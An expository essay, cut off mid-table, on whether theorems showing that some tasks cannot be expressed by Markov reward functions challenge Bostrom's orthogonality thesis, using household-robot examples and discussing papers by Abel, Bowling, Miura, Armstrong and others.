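# Whether limits on Markov reward restrict the goals an intelligent agent can hold

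## Reward functions, final goals and the orthogonality thesis

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. Researchers usually treat the reward as the program's goal and make it Markov, meaning that the reward at each step can depend on the current situation, the action and what immediately follows, but not on anything earlier. The orthogonality thesis comes from a different literature, the philosophy of advanced AI. It is Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent pursues for its own sake.

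The proof that Markov rewards cannot capture every task bears on the orthogonality thesis. If goals are rewards, and some tasks have no reward, there may be goals that no intelligent agent can have. One view is that such goals exist. Another is that the problem disappears once the agent keeps a full record of its past. A third is that the limit applies to whoever writes the reward, not to the agent. No single author seems to have published the whole challenge to the thesis, so anyone assessing it has to piece it together from papers on reward and papers on the thesis.

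### Reward, step by step

A household robot might start in the hall with two moves left before its battery runs out. The robot is the agent, and the flat it acts on is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state (robot in the hall, robot in the kitchen), the agent takes an action, and a reward and the next state follow. The owner has set the rewards so that sweeping the hall earns 2 and sweeping the kitchen, where the crumbs are, earns 6. Walking from the hall to the kitchen earns nothing, and one time in five the door sticks and the robot stays in the hall.

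A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each situation. Under one policy, the robot sweeps wherever it is and earns 2 on each of its two moves. Under a second policy, it heads for the kitchen whenever it is in the hall and sweeps once it gets there. This earns 0 and then 6 four times in five. The other time, the door sticks, and the robot uses its second move on the door and earns nothing.

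Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies the second reward, γ² multiplies the third, and so on. The discounted sum is the return, and its average over everything chance might do is the expected return:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

With γ at 0.9, sweeping the hall twice is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 and the kitchen policy is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 6 = 4.32, so a robot that maximises expected return goes for the kitchen. With γ at 0.5, the values are 3 and 2.4, so the robot should stay in the hall. The flat and the rewards are the same in both cases, so the discount factor is part of the goal, and a reward function without one does not settle what the agent should do.

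In the example, the second sweep of the hall earns 2, just like the first, although the hall is presumably clean by then. The owner cannot fix this by changing the rewards, because the state records only where the robot stands. If the state also recorded whether the hall still needs sweeping, the two sweeps could earn different amounts.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a reward function as a fixed assignment of numbers to states, to pairs of state and action, or to triples of state, action and next state. This Markov restriction excludes rewards that depend on the history, meaning the full sequence of what the agent has observed and done. They focus on this case because Markov rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, and because economists, psychologists and biologists also tend to think of reward as the immediate worth of a state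 of affairs. Rewards that depend on history may also be a poor target for learning, since the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. John McCarthy, who helped found AI research, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if both men are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

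Sutton's hypothesis is too loose to prove or refute as stated, so Bowling and colleagues define each phrase. "Goals and purposes" become preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. The agent is maximising a cumulative sum when it prefers whichever policy has the higher expected total from some point in time onwards. "Well thought of" means that for any such preference there exist a reward and a discount that rank policies in the same order. The Markov restriction comes from the word "received", which they take to mean that the agent gets the number, or can work it out, from its most recent experience. Sutton's sentence does not contain the word Markov, and a broader reading of "received" gives a different hypothesis.

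Some researchers in the field doubt the hypothesis. In their lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among three implicit assumptions that researchers should relax. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes it as central to current theory, but cites recent theoretical work according to which it does not cover some meaningful goals.

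In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) apply to rewards the linguistic distinction between the form of an expression and its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. If every reward in the robot's flat is multiplied by ten, the two policies are worth 38 and 43.2, but the kitchen is still the better choice, so the robot has the same reason to do the same thing. On their account, the numbers are notation and the content of the goal is a preference over ways of behaving, so two different reward functions can have the same content.

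Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that for some pairings of task and environment, no Markov reward function gives the right ranking. This means that one notation for goals cannot express every goal in every environment. People can disagree about whether the result also applies to the minds that hold goals.

### What Bostrom claimed

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." Bostrom restates this as the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

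Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the narrow sense of instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who, when he plans ahead, would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be a superb planner and so count as intelligent in this sense. His other examples are an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that maximises the number of paperclips. A goal's strangeness is separate from the difficulty of expressing it as a reward. The paperclip goal is strange, but it is about as easy to express as any goal could be, with one point for each paperclip made.

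Bostrom qualifies the orthogonality thesis with "more or less" to allow for what he calls weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because those take memory. For an agent to have a motivation, the motivation may need to connect with the agent's decision processes, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it has an urgent desire to be stupid.

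The first two constraints mainly affect agents of low intelligence, which are too simple to hold some goals. The third concerns goals about the agent's own intelligence. Bostrom does not exclude any goal because of its mathematical form or because it depends on the past. He offers his constraints as examples, so there may be others, but it would be surprising if the qualifier "more or less" allowed for a large class of goals that no agent could hold at any level of intelligence.

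The words "in principle" also limit the thesis. Bostrom adds in a footnote that his claim is only that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible. He does not claim that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

### Narrower and stronger versions

Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but began by conceding that it is false if taken literally. His example was an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement (a true statement that a given reasoning system cannot prove) of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Armstrong excluded goals that refer to the agent's intelligence, whether openly, like wanting to be much less efficient, or indirectly, like wanting to impress people who want the agent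 to be much less efficient. He also excluded goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that takes the agent twenty years to consult.

Armstrong defends a restricted thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He distinguishes agents that could exist in theory from agents that people could build. For agents that people could build, he makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on what their final goals could be. This weaker claim could be true even if there were an isolated goal that nobody could build into a machine.

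Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that no efficient algorithm in the real world could have some particular goal G. It follows, he argues, that a human society with a million years, huge resources and strong motivation would fail to design such an algorithm, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning would train a highly efficient agent to follow G. But showing that reinforcement learning cannot teach G would establish only the second consequence. The claim about all efficient algorithms would still need its own argument.

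*General purpose intelligence*, an earlier forum draft of the same paper, uses "Incompleteness" for the weakest claim an opponent of the orthogonality thesis must defend, which is that there are some goals no superintelligence designed by us could have. (This is unrelated to incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.) "Convergence" is the stronger claim that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Most disputes over the thesis have been about convergence, particularly whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to adopt moral goals. A challenge based on the limits of reward is an incompleteness claim and does not depend on what is morally right.

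In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that optimises it. The strong form adds that this agent needs no special twist or defect and is as tractable as its goal. For example, if aliens offered to pay for every paperclip, people would have no particular intellectual difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally capable agent that wants the money.

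An objection can therefore refute the strong form of the thesis without refuting the weak form. For example, if an agent with a certain goal could exist, but only with machinery that a worker paid to do the same task would not need, the strong form is false but the weak form still holds.

Yudkowsky also excludes goals about how the agent thinks, such as making paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips. He excludes impossible goals too, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because no policy achieves them. Armstrong allows that an agent can have a logically impossible goal, though it will find that it cannot achieve it. Yudkowsky's test is whether an agent can optimise a goal, while Armstrong's is whether it can have one, and the two are easy to confuse when asking which goals are available to an agent.

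### From reward to goal

Connecting reward to the orthogonality thesis requires a reason to treat an agent's reward function as its final goal. Defenders of the thesis have given one themselves. Armstrong writes that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, which the agent gets for bringing about states of the world that satisfy the goal. He uses this to argue that ideal reward maximisers could have any such goal.

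In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues for the orthogonality thesis from current practice. Engineers can train a system to become excellent at optimising almost any reward function, so Dung suggests that the reward function is independent of the system's skill in the same way that a final goal is supposed to be independent of intelligence. The argument requires that the reward not be too sparse, and it relies on an undemanding notion of a goal as a pattern in behaviour. Dung also leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If they could not, then a system with those abilities could have been trained only on certain rewards, which would restrict the goals it could have.

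Both men linked reward functions to final goals to support the orthogonality thesis, but an opponent can try to use the same link against it. If an agent gets its final goal from a reward function, then it seemingly couldn't hold a goal that no reward function expresses. Whether that follows depends on which of four questions is under discussion.

1. Which goals can a reward function *express*? This is a mathematical question. Given a certain description of the state, does any assignment of numbers rank policies, or courses of events, as the goal requires?
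2. Which goals can a designer *specify*? A suitable reward may exist without anyone finding it. Abel and colleagues quote the complaint that it is hard to put a meaningful price on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Armstrong adds that programmers may instil exactly the goal they intended and realise later that it was the wrong one.
3. Which goals can an agent *represent*? The agent needs enough memory and computing power to keep track of whatever its goal depends on. Bowling and colleagues remark that a bounded agent may be unable to compute a reward that draws on its complete history.
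4. Which goals does training *produce*? An agent comes out of training with some disposition or other, and it is a further question whether that matches the reward.

Parts of this division already appear in the technical papers. Abel and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. They separate the question of what task Alice has in mind from the question of what signal would convey it to Bob, and note that Alice may know far more about the task than Bob can represent. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the case where the preferences belong to the agent from the case where they belong to a designer whose observations differ from the agent's.

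The answers differ even for a household errand. Suppose an owner wants a robot to feed the cat once this evening. The cat empties the bowl within minutes and then sits beside it looking hungry, so the robot's camera shows the same scene before and after the first meal.

Whether a Markov reward can express a goal depends on what the state records. If a robot is meant to feed a cat exactly once a day, but its state is only the camera picture, filling the bowl must earn the same reward every time. If that reward is higher than the reward for waiting, two meals earn more than one. If it is lower, skipping the meal earns more than serving one, and if the two are equal, the robot has no reason to prefer any number of meals. No choice of rewards makes a single meal the best option. Adding a record of whether the cat has eaten today to the state lets the owner reward the first meal and penalise any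 other.

The owner may not use that line even though it is available. If she is worried about the cat going hungry when she writes the reward, she may give one point for every filled bowl and come home to an overfed cat. She would have specified the wrong reward, even though she could have written one that expressed what she wanted.

Whether an agent can represent a goal is a separate question from whether a reward function can express it. A child can hold the goal of feeding the cat once without any reward function, and needs only to remember until bedtime whether she has already fed it. A robot that loses its memory between trips to the kitchen cannot do the same, however carefully its owner wrote the reward, unless it can tell from its surroundings, such as a spoon it left on the counter, that it has fed the cat.

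Suppose the robot has a good memory and the correct reward, and is trained in a home where the cat meows before dinner and sleeps afterwards. Feeding the cat once and feeding it whenever it meows earn the same reward every evening, so the reward alone does not determine which behavior the robot will learn. The difference should appear if the robot moves to a house where the cat keeps meowing after dinner.

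## The case that goals beyond Markov reward are goals no agent can hold

The robot that had to feed the cat exactly once lacked information, because its camera showed the same scene before and after the meal. Abel and colleagues proved that Markov rewards can fail to express a task even when the state contains everything needed to predict what happens next. Anyone who thinks the limits of reward also limit what an intelligent agent can want has to start from this proof. How much the proof supports that view depends on what counts as a task and what it takes for a reward to express one.

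### What the theorem covers

Researchers often describe a task by naming the best policy or the place the agent should reach. Abel and colleagues thought such descriptions left out too much. In a textbook example, an agent on a small grid has to reach a goal square and avoid a burning square. "Reach the goal quickly" identifies the best behaviour, but it makes walking straight into the fire and standing still at the start equally bad.

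"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" therefore defines tasks in three richer ways. A set of acceptable policies divides all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, into good and bad ones. A policy order ranks policies and may leave some pairs unranked. A trajectory order ranks fixed-length sequences of events, so it can express a preference such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, getting halfway within twenty.

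A reward function realises a task in an environment when the returns it produces from the starting state satisfy the task. For a policy order, the policies' expected returns must follow the required order, and for a trajectory order, the trajectories' returns must do so. For a set of acceptable policies, the strict standard requires all of them to tie for the highest expected return, with every other policy getting less. A looser standard lets the acceptable policies differ in expected return, as long as each gets more than every unacceptable one.

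The main result, Theorem 4.1, is that for each of the three kinds of task, some pairs of environment and task have no Markov reward function that realises the task. This isn't true of every environment. If a robot never leaves one room and the room never changes, a policy is just a choice of one action, and a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest realises any set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho's later informal restatement, that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies no Markov reward can realise, is therefore too strong. The 2021 paper contains only the remark that failures probably exist for any number of states and actions greater than one.

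### One language in each room

Suppose two parents want their toddler to hear both Welsh and English, one in the kitchen and the other in the nursery, but don't mind which language goes with which room. Their household robot starts in the kitchen and alternates between the two rooms regardless of what it says. In each room it can speak Welsh (action 1) or English (action 2).

There are four deterministic policies. π₁₂ means Welsh in the kitchen and English in the nursery, and the others are labelled in the same way. The parents accept π₁₂ and π₂₁, and reject π₁₁ (Welsh everywhere) and π₂₂ (English everywhere). In their proof, Abel and colleagues use a task with this structure, which they compare to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

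Let k₁ and k₂ be the rewards for speaking Welsh and English in the kitchen, and n₁ and n₂ the rewards for speaking them in the nursery. A robot that follows πᵢⱼ earns kᵢ, then nⱼ, then kᵢ again, and so on, which gives

V(πᵢⱼ) = kᵢ + γnⱼ + γ²kᵢ + γ³nⱼ + … = (kᵢ + γnⱼ) / (1 − γ²)

Adding up the two acceptable policies gives

V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = (k₁ + k₂ + γn₁ + γn₂) / (1 − γ²)

The two unacceptable policies add up to the same thing, because each pair of policies uses each of the four rewards once:

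V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂)

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are always equal, so no choice of rewards meets even the looser standard. The strict standard requires π₁₂ and π₂₁ to tie for the highest value. The other two policies must then average that same value, and since neither can exceed it, both must equal it. The rewards therefore give the robot no reason to avoid them.

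The parents might try giving the robot a reward of 1 for speaking Welsh in the kitchen, 1 for English in the nursery and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.9, π₁₂ is worth 10, π₁₁ about 5.3, π₂₂ about 4.7 and π₂₁ 0. The robot will do something the parents like, but only because they have picked a room for each language. The opposite arrangement, π₂₁, ranks last even though they would like it just as much.

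Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward can express the task, even if the designer can also choose either the discount factor or how the rooms connect. The same is true when the task is posed as an ordering of two-step trajectories, where the good ones are Welsh then English and English then Welsh. Including the last language spoken in the state would solve the parents' problem, but the theorem takes the states as given.

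*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) describes the same failure geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward corresponds to a direction, and a policy's value is how far its point lies in that direction. A single reward with a pass mark can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones only if the region spanned by the acceptable points doesn't overlap the region spanned by the unacceptable ones. In the house with two rooms, the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. The acceptable policies are at opposite corners, so the line between them crosses the line between the unacceptable ones.

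Miura also shows how to express the parents' wish without changing the states or dropping the Markov restriction, by using two rewards and setting a minimum for each total. Whenever the robot speaks English, one reward is 1 and the other is −1. With γ at 0.9, the discounted amount of English is 0 under π₁₁, about 4.7 under π₁₂, about 5.3 under π₂₁ and 10 under π₂₂. Miura's minimums are 2 and −8, which together accept any amount from 2 to 8, so only π₁₂ and π₂₁ pass. The method works for any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy produces the same behaviour as an unacceptable one. The agent has to meet every minimum and doesn't maximise anything. The parents' wish is therefore beyond Markov reward only if the reward must be a single number that the agent maximises.

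### Going round in circles

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a set of policies to be the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward. There must be a way to permit one or more actions in each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that take only permitted actions. The condition is sufficient because a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. It is necessary because the value of each action in each state is the same under every optimal policy.

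A policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is therefore optimal too. This rules out the goal "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Left, right, up and down would all have to be optimal in every square, so wandering at random would be as good as going straight. On a grid of nine squares, the four policies the designer wants would tie with 262,140 others.

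In a plain-language account of their work, Abel and colleagues use the task of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If both directions are optimal at every square on the route, it's also optimal to alternate forever between one step clockwise and one step back, but a robot doing this never gets round the grid. Whether a clockwise step helps depends on which way the robot was already going, and you can't tell that from its position.

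A single Markov reward also cannot make a random policy the only optimal one. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then always playing rock is optimal too. The theorem of Abel and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because they consider only deterministic policies.

Abel and colleagues give a different test for sets of acceptable policies. Any acceptable policy must be reachable from any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. The parents' task fails because changing the language in one room turns π₁₂ into either π₁₁ or π₂₂, and both are forbidden. Passing the test is necessary under either standard but not sufficient under the strict one. If the parents accept everything except English in both rooms, the three acceptable policies pass the test, but making them tie gives π₂₂ the same value. The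 looser standard is easy to meet here by giving more reward for Welsh in each room, but the robot will then always prefer Welsh, even though the parents have no preference among the three policies.

These facts about neighbouring policies lead to an algorithm that compares the acceptable policies with the unacceptable ones that differ from them in a single state, and turns the comparisons into linear inequalities. For any finite environment and any set of acceptable policies, it either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Similar algorithms exist for policy orders and trajectory orders.

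### A case that depends on where the agent starts

Abel and colleagues also describe a simpler failure. Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen and stays there forever if it speaks English. The designer wants it to speak English in the kitchen and Welsh in the nursery. No reward function can rank this policy above speaking English in both rooms, because the robot never enters the nursery under either policy and so receives the same reward.

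Bowling and colleagues call this a "steady state" failure. They call the parents' problem an "entailment" failure, because making the two acceptable policies optimal entails making the others optimal too. The steady-state failure is much less useful to someone challenging the orthogonality thesis. Miura sets such cases aside as degenerate. They also disappear under the condition in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that an optimal policy must be best from every state, not only from the start. Penalising Welsh in the kitchen and English in the nursery is then enough.

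A person might still have a goal of this kind. For example, someone who never finds a lost wallet may want to be the sort of person who would return one. But that goal is hard to express because the scoring covers only what happens from the starting state onwards. Requiring good behaviour from every state still leaves the parents' task inexpressible.

### How common the failures are

Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on small environments to find out whether inexpressible tasks were rare. By default, the environments had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and recorded the share that some Markov reward could realise. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the size of the sets, the randomness of the environment and how much the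 acceptable policies differed from each other.

In nearly every condition, some sets of acceptable policies were inexpressible. The share that a reward could express fell as the sets got larger, and fell most strikingly as the policies in them became less alike. Many sets met the looser standard but failed the strict one. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

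The effect of similarity between policies is what we would expect mathematically. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies. Each differs from 8 others in a single state and from the remaining 72 in two or more. If the agent visits every state, a reward can make a policy and one of those 8 the only optimal policies among the 81, but it can't do this for a policy and any of the 72, because policies that follow one of the pair in some states and the other in the rest would also be optimal.

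Abel and colleagues take the results as evidence that inexpressible tasks occur outside "manufactured corner cases". That seems right for randomly drawn sets of policies, but people would rarely want such a set. In an environment with four states and three actions, there are 7⁴ = 2,401 ways to permit at least one action in each state, so only 2,401 sets of policies can be exactly the optimal ones. There are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets of policies. Counted this way, almost all tasks are beyond Markov reward, but almost all of them are arbitrary collections of behaviours with nothing in common. The experiment doesn't measure how often people's or machines' goals have the structure of the parents' wish.

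A second experiment tested a task that a reward could express. On the grid with the fire, where the agent slips sideways 35 percent of the time, Abel and colleagues chose two acceptable policies that were extremely cautious near the fire. They generated a reward for them and trained a standard learning program on it 50 times. The program quickly learned to follow one of the two policies. When they trained it on the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. A good reward can therefore express a different task from the one intended.

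### From tasks to agents

The challenge to the orthogonality thesis goes from these results about tasks to a conclusion about agents. Its most persuasive version is something like this:

1. Every goal that an intelligent agent holds is a matter of maximising the expected total of some reward.
2. In some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses.
3. The only rewards an agent can maximise are Markov rewards, so a task that no Markov reward expresses is out of reach of any reward the agent could have. (This is the step from "Markov reward" to "any reward".)
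4. So there are goals that no intelligent agent can hold, at any level of intelligence.

It is a theorem that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, but the conclusion that no agent can hold them as goals also depends on the unproved claim that every agent's reward is Markov. An agent whose reward depended on its past could hold the parents' goal and still maximise reward. In an appendix of anticipated questions, Abel and colleagues accept that the failures all come from the Markov restriction and call it sensible to consider rewards that depend on history.

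The restriction is more than a convention, because the number of possible histories grows quickly and a bounded agent has limited memory. These are reasons to doubt that an agent could use *every* history, but they don't rule out goals that require little memory, such as that of the parents' robot, which needs to remember only one word.

The claim that all goals amount to maximising reward has better-known supporters, most obviously Sutton, whose reward hypothesis dates to 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. If the hypothesis is true, it should be impossible for an agent to have a goal that isn't about reward.

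Sutton's hypothesis is about goals in general, but the challenge needs some goals to be exceptions. Suppose "reward" means Markov reward. If the parents' wish is a goal, it is a counterexample to the hypothesis, so the challenger can't use the hypothesis to explain why agents can't hold it. If the wish is not a goal, the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that an agent could hold it. Now suppose "reward" includes rewards that depend on the past. The hypothesis is then consistent with the theorem, but an agent can still hold the goal. None of these readings shows that there is a goal no agent can hold.

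The challenger needs a claim about intelligent agents that doesn't also define what a goal is. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to making one. Sutton is a co-author, but a footnote separates the paper's hypothesis from his own. Its hypothesis is that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as means by which an agent gets as much reward as it can. For example, a squirrel that tries to minimise hunger needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. On this view, pursuing a simple reward in a complicated enough world requires perception, memory, social intelligence and the other abilities that go with intelligence.

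Silver and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, though nobody rewarded it for either. This is good evidence that maximising one simple reward can produce several abilities, at least in a board game, but much weaker evidence that all intelligence works this way. They offer the general claim as a conjecture, with no theoretical guarantee about how efficiently such agents would learn.

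Even if they are right, the challenger's argument is missing two more steps. They argue that maximising *some* reward is enough to produce intelligence, but the challenger needs it to be *necessary*, so that an intelligent agent could have no other kind of goal. The challenger also needs the reward to be Markov, but they don't limit themselves to Markov rewards. In their account, the environment produces the reward, and its response can depend on everything the agent has observed and done. One of their examples is a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt, and an environment that can count those attempts can also keep track of which language the robot used in the kitchen.

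*Reward is enough* is an awkward source for a critic of the orthogonality thesis, because Silver and colleagues think intelligence could emerge under a great many rewards. They write that the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal to the goal that it is ...". They imagine an agent that gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect many pebbles, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology or set up a corporation. This is very close to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, except that Silver and colleagues use the silly goal to help explain how the agent became intelligent.

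Others have also disputed their hypothesis directly. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute that a single-number reward is sufficient. Miura's construction illustrates this objection, since an agent that keeps two totals above their minimums does what the parents want without maximising a single reward. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that maximising reward fails to explain many activities associated with intelligence, including learning, language and imitation. If either objection succeeds, the claim that every intelligent agent is a reward maximiser loses its main support.

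In a footnote, Bowling and colleagues suggest that a system able to achieve all that we mean by goals and purposes would have to maximise expected cumulative reward, "at least implicitly". The word "implicitly" helps the challenger, because it would cover minds that contain nothing resembling a reward signal. But Bowling and colleagues present this claim only as a possible consequence of combining Sutton's hypothesis with McCarthy's definition of intelligence, so it can't independently support Sutton's hypothesis. The claim also concerns a system that could achieve every goal, whereas a machine that cares only about counting sand on Boracay need not be able to do anything else.

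### Whether these tasks are goals

The challenge also assumes that the tasks in the theorem are goals in Bostrom's sense. Bowling and colleagues doubt that a list of acceptable policies is a good account of having a goal. If the goal already specifies what to do in every state, intelligence would amount to looking up the policy and carrying it out.

An example from Abel and colleagues, meant to show that one reward may not serve in two environments, illustrates the worry. Imagine two houses, each with two rooms and a pair of buttons. In the first house, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 sends it to the other room. In the second house the buttons do the opposite. The task is to press button 1 in the first room and button 2 in the second. This takes the robot to the first room and keeps it there in one house, and does the same with the second room in the other. A reward that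 depends only on the room can express the task in either house, but no single one works in both. (A reward that also depended on the button would solve the problem.)

An agent that wanted to be in the first room would press different buttons in the two houses, but the same reward would work in both. Most things people call goals are like this. A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips wherever it is, and it can use its intelligence to work out which arm movements to make. If the theorem applied only to lists of required movements, it would have very little to do with final goals.

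The challenger can fairly reply that the theorem applies to trajectory orders too. The parents' wish is about what their toddler hears, and they could state it without mentioning the robot. It's an ordinary preference about how things go over time. "Visit each of my grandparents once" or "take turns" would raise similar problems if the state left out what had already happened. So at least some of the tasks beyond Markov reward look like real goals.

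### What the challenge would prove if it worked

The challenge from reward would establish what Armstrong calls incompleteness, the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could hold some goals, and he accepts that incompleteness contradicts the thesis. If no agent could hold a goal, no superintelligence designed by humans could hold it either. Incompleteness requires less than this, since it would be true even if some conceivable mind could hold the goal but human engineers could never build a machine that did.

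Even if the challenge succeeded completely, it would not show that intelligent agents converge on a small set of goals. The parents' four policies form 15 non-empty sets. A Markov reward can express 9 of them on the strict standard and 13 on the looser one, which excludes only the parents' own wish and its opposite, the same language in both rooms. The remaining goals include Welsh everywhere and English everywhere, so two equally intelligent robots could still want completely different things. Outside the house, a Markov reward can easily express the goals of the sand counter, the pebble collector and the paperclip maximiser. The challenge would therefore give no support to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come round to decent values.

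Armstrong argues against convergence by considering designers who try to avoid it. Suppose a designer has a certain goal, wants a superintelligence that shares it, and knows that machines tend to drift towards some other goal. If convergence were true, nearly every such designer would fail, whatever precautions they took. Armstrong finds this very unlikely. He concedes that the argument is weaker against incompleteness, because it is more plausible that designers would fail with some goals than with nearly all of them.

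That leaves more room for a challenge based on reward than for one based on morality. But Armstrong also asks anyone who denies the thesis to produce a particular goal G and strong arguments that no efficient real-world agent could have it. The parents' wish is a candidate for G only if the robot can't keep track of a single word.

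## The case that a full record of the past removes the limit

Suppose the parents' robot now carries a note that is blank at first and can hold a single word. The robot starts in the kitchen and alternates between the two rooms as before. It writes down the first language it speaks and never changes the entry, so from then on the note holds one bit of information.

The parents can now write a reward that expresses what they want. The first word earns nothing, whichever language it is in. After that, the robot earns 1 in the kitchen for speaking the language on the note, 1 in the nursery for speaking the other one, and 0 for anything else. With γ at 0.9, Welsh in the kitchen and English in the nursery (π₁₂) is worth

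0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

The opposite arrangement, π₂₁, also has a value of 9. A robot that speaks Welsh everywhere gets a reward of 1 each time it returns to the kitchen and nothing in the nursery, for a value of about 4.3. Speaking English everywhere has the same value. The two acceptable policies tie for the highest value, so the reward meets even the strict standard.

The earlier proof depended on each pair of policies using the same four rewards, which is no longer the case. The robot speaks English in the nursery under both π₁₂ and π₂₂, but with "Welsh" on its note under π₁₂ and "English" on its note under π₂₂, so the parents can now give the two cases different rewards.

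The note also makes new policies possible, such as starting with Welsh in the kitchen and speaking only English there from then on. If we count the blank note as a separate case, there are five states and 32 deterministic policies. Eight of them are optimal, and they produce only the two patterns of speech the parents asked for. Optimal policies that produce the same pattern differ only in what the robot would do in states it never reaches.

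According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolved the same counterexample with a simple procedure for constructing states. This doesn't refute the 2021 theorem, which takes the states as given. But a state that is good enough for predicting where the robot will go next need not be good enough for judging whether the parents are getting what they want.

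The remedy is much older than the theorem. *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) already took for granted that ordinary decision processes can handle rewards that depend on the past if their states record enough history. The difficulty was deciding what to record, so the paper presented an algorithm that automatically builds the larger set of states from a description of the desired behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen.

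Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, use the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has ordered it and is still waiting. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the robot may learn to make coffee all the time or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making it takes. Adding a variable that records whether an order is outstanding fixes this. They write that adding information to the state can always make such a reward Markov, "except for pathological cases". Nobody has to specify this information by hand, because their programs learn from experience what to remember. The method in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) does the same by looking for patterns in the past that affect the reward.

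### A reward for any utility over histories

Bowling and colleagues give a recipe that covers far more than one household. It starts from a utility function u, which assigns a number to every history, with higher numbers for histories that the agent likes better. At each step the agent receives the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the latest observation and action, and h·t is the history with t added at the end.

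Take the robot that should feed the cat exactly once. It checks on the cat three times in an evening, and each time it either fills the bowl or waits. On one evening it feeds, waits and then feeds again. Its owner might value the evening like this as it goes along:

| History so far | Utility | Payment for the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | – |
| Feed | 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Feed, wait | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
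| Feed, wait, feed | 4 | 4 − 10 = −6 |

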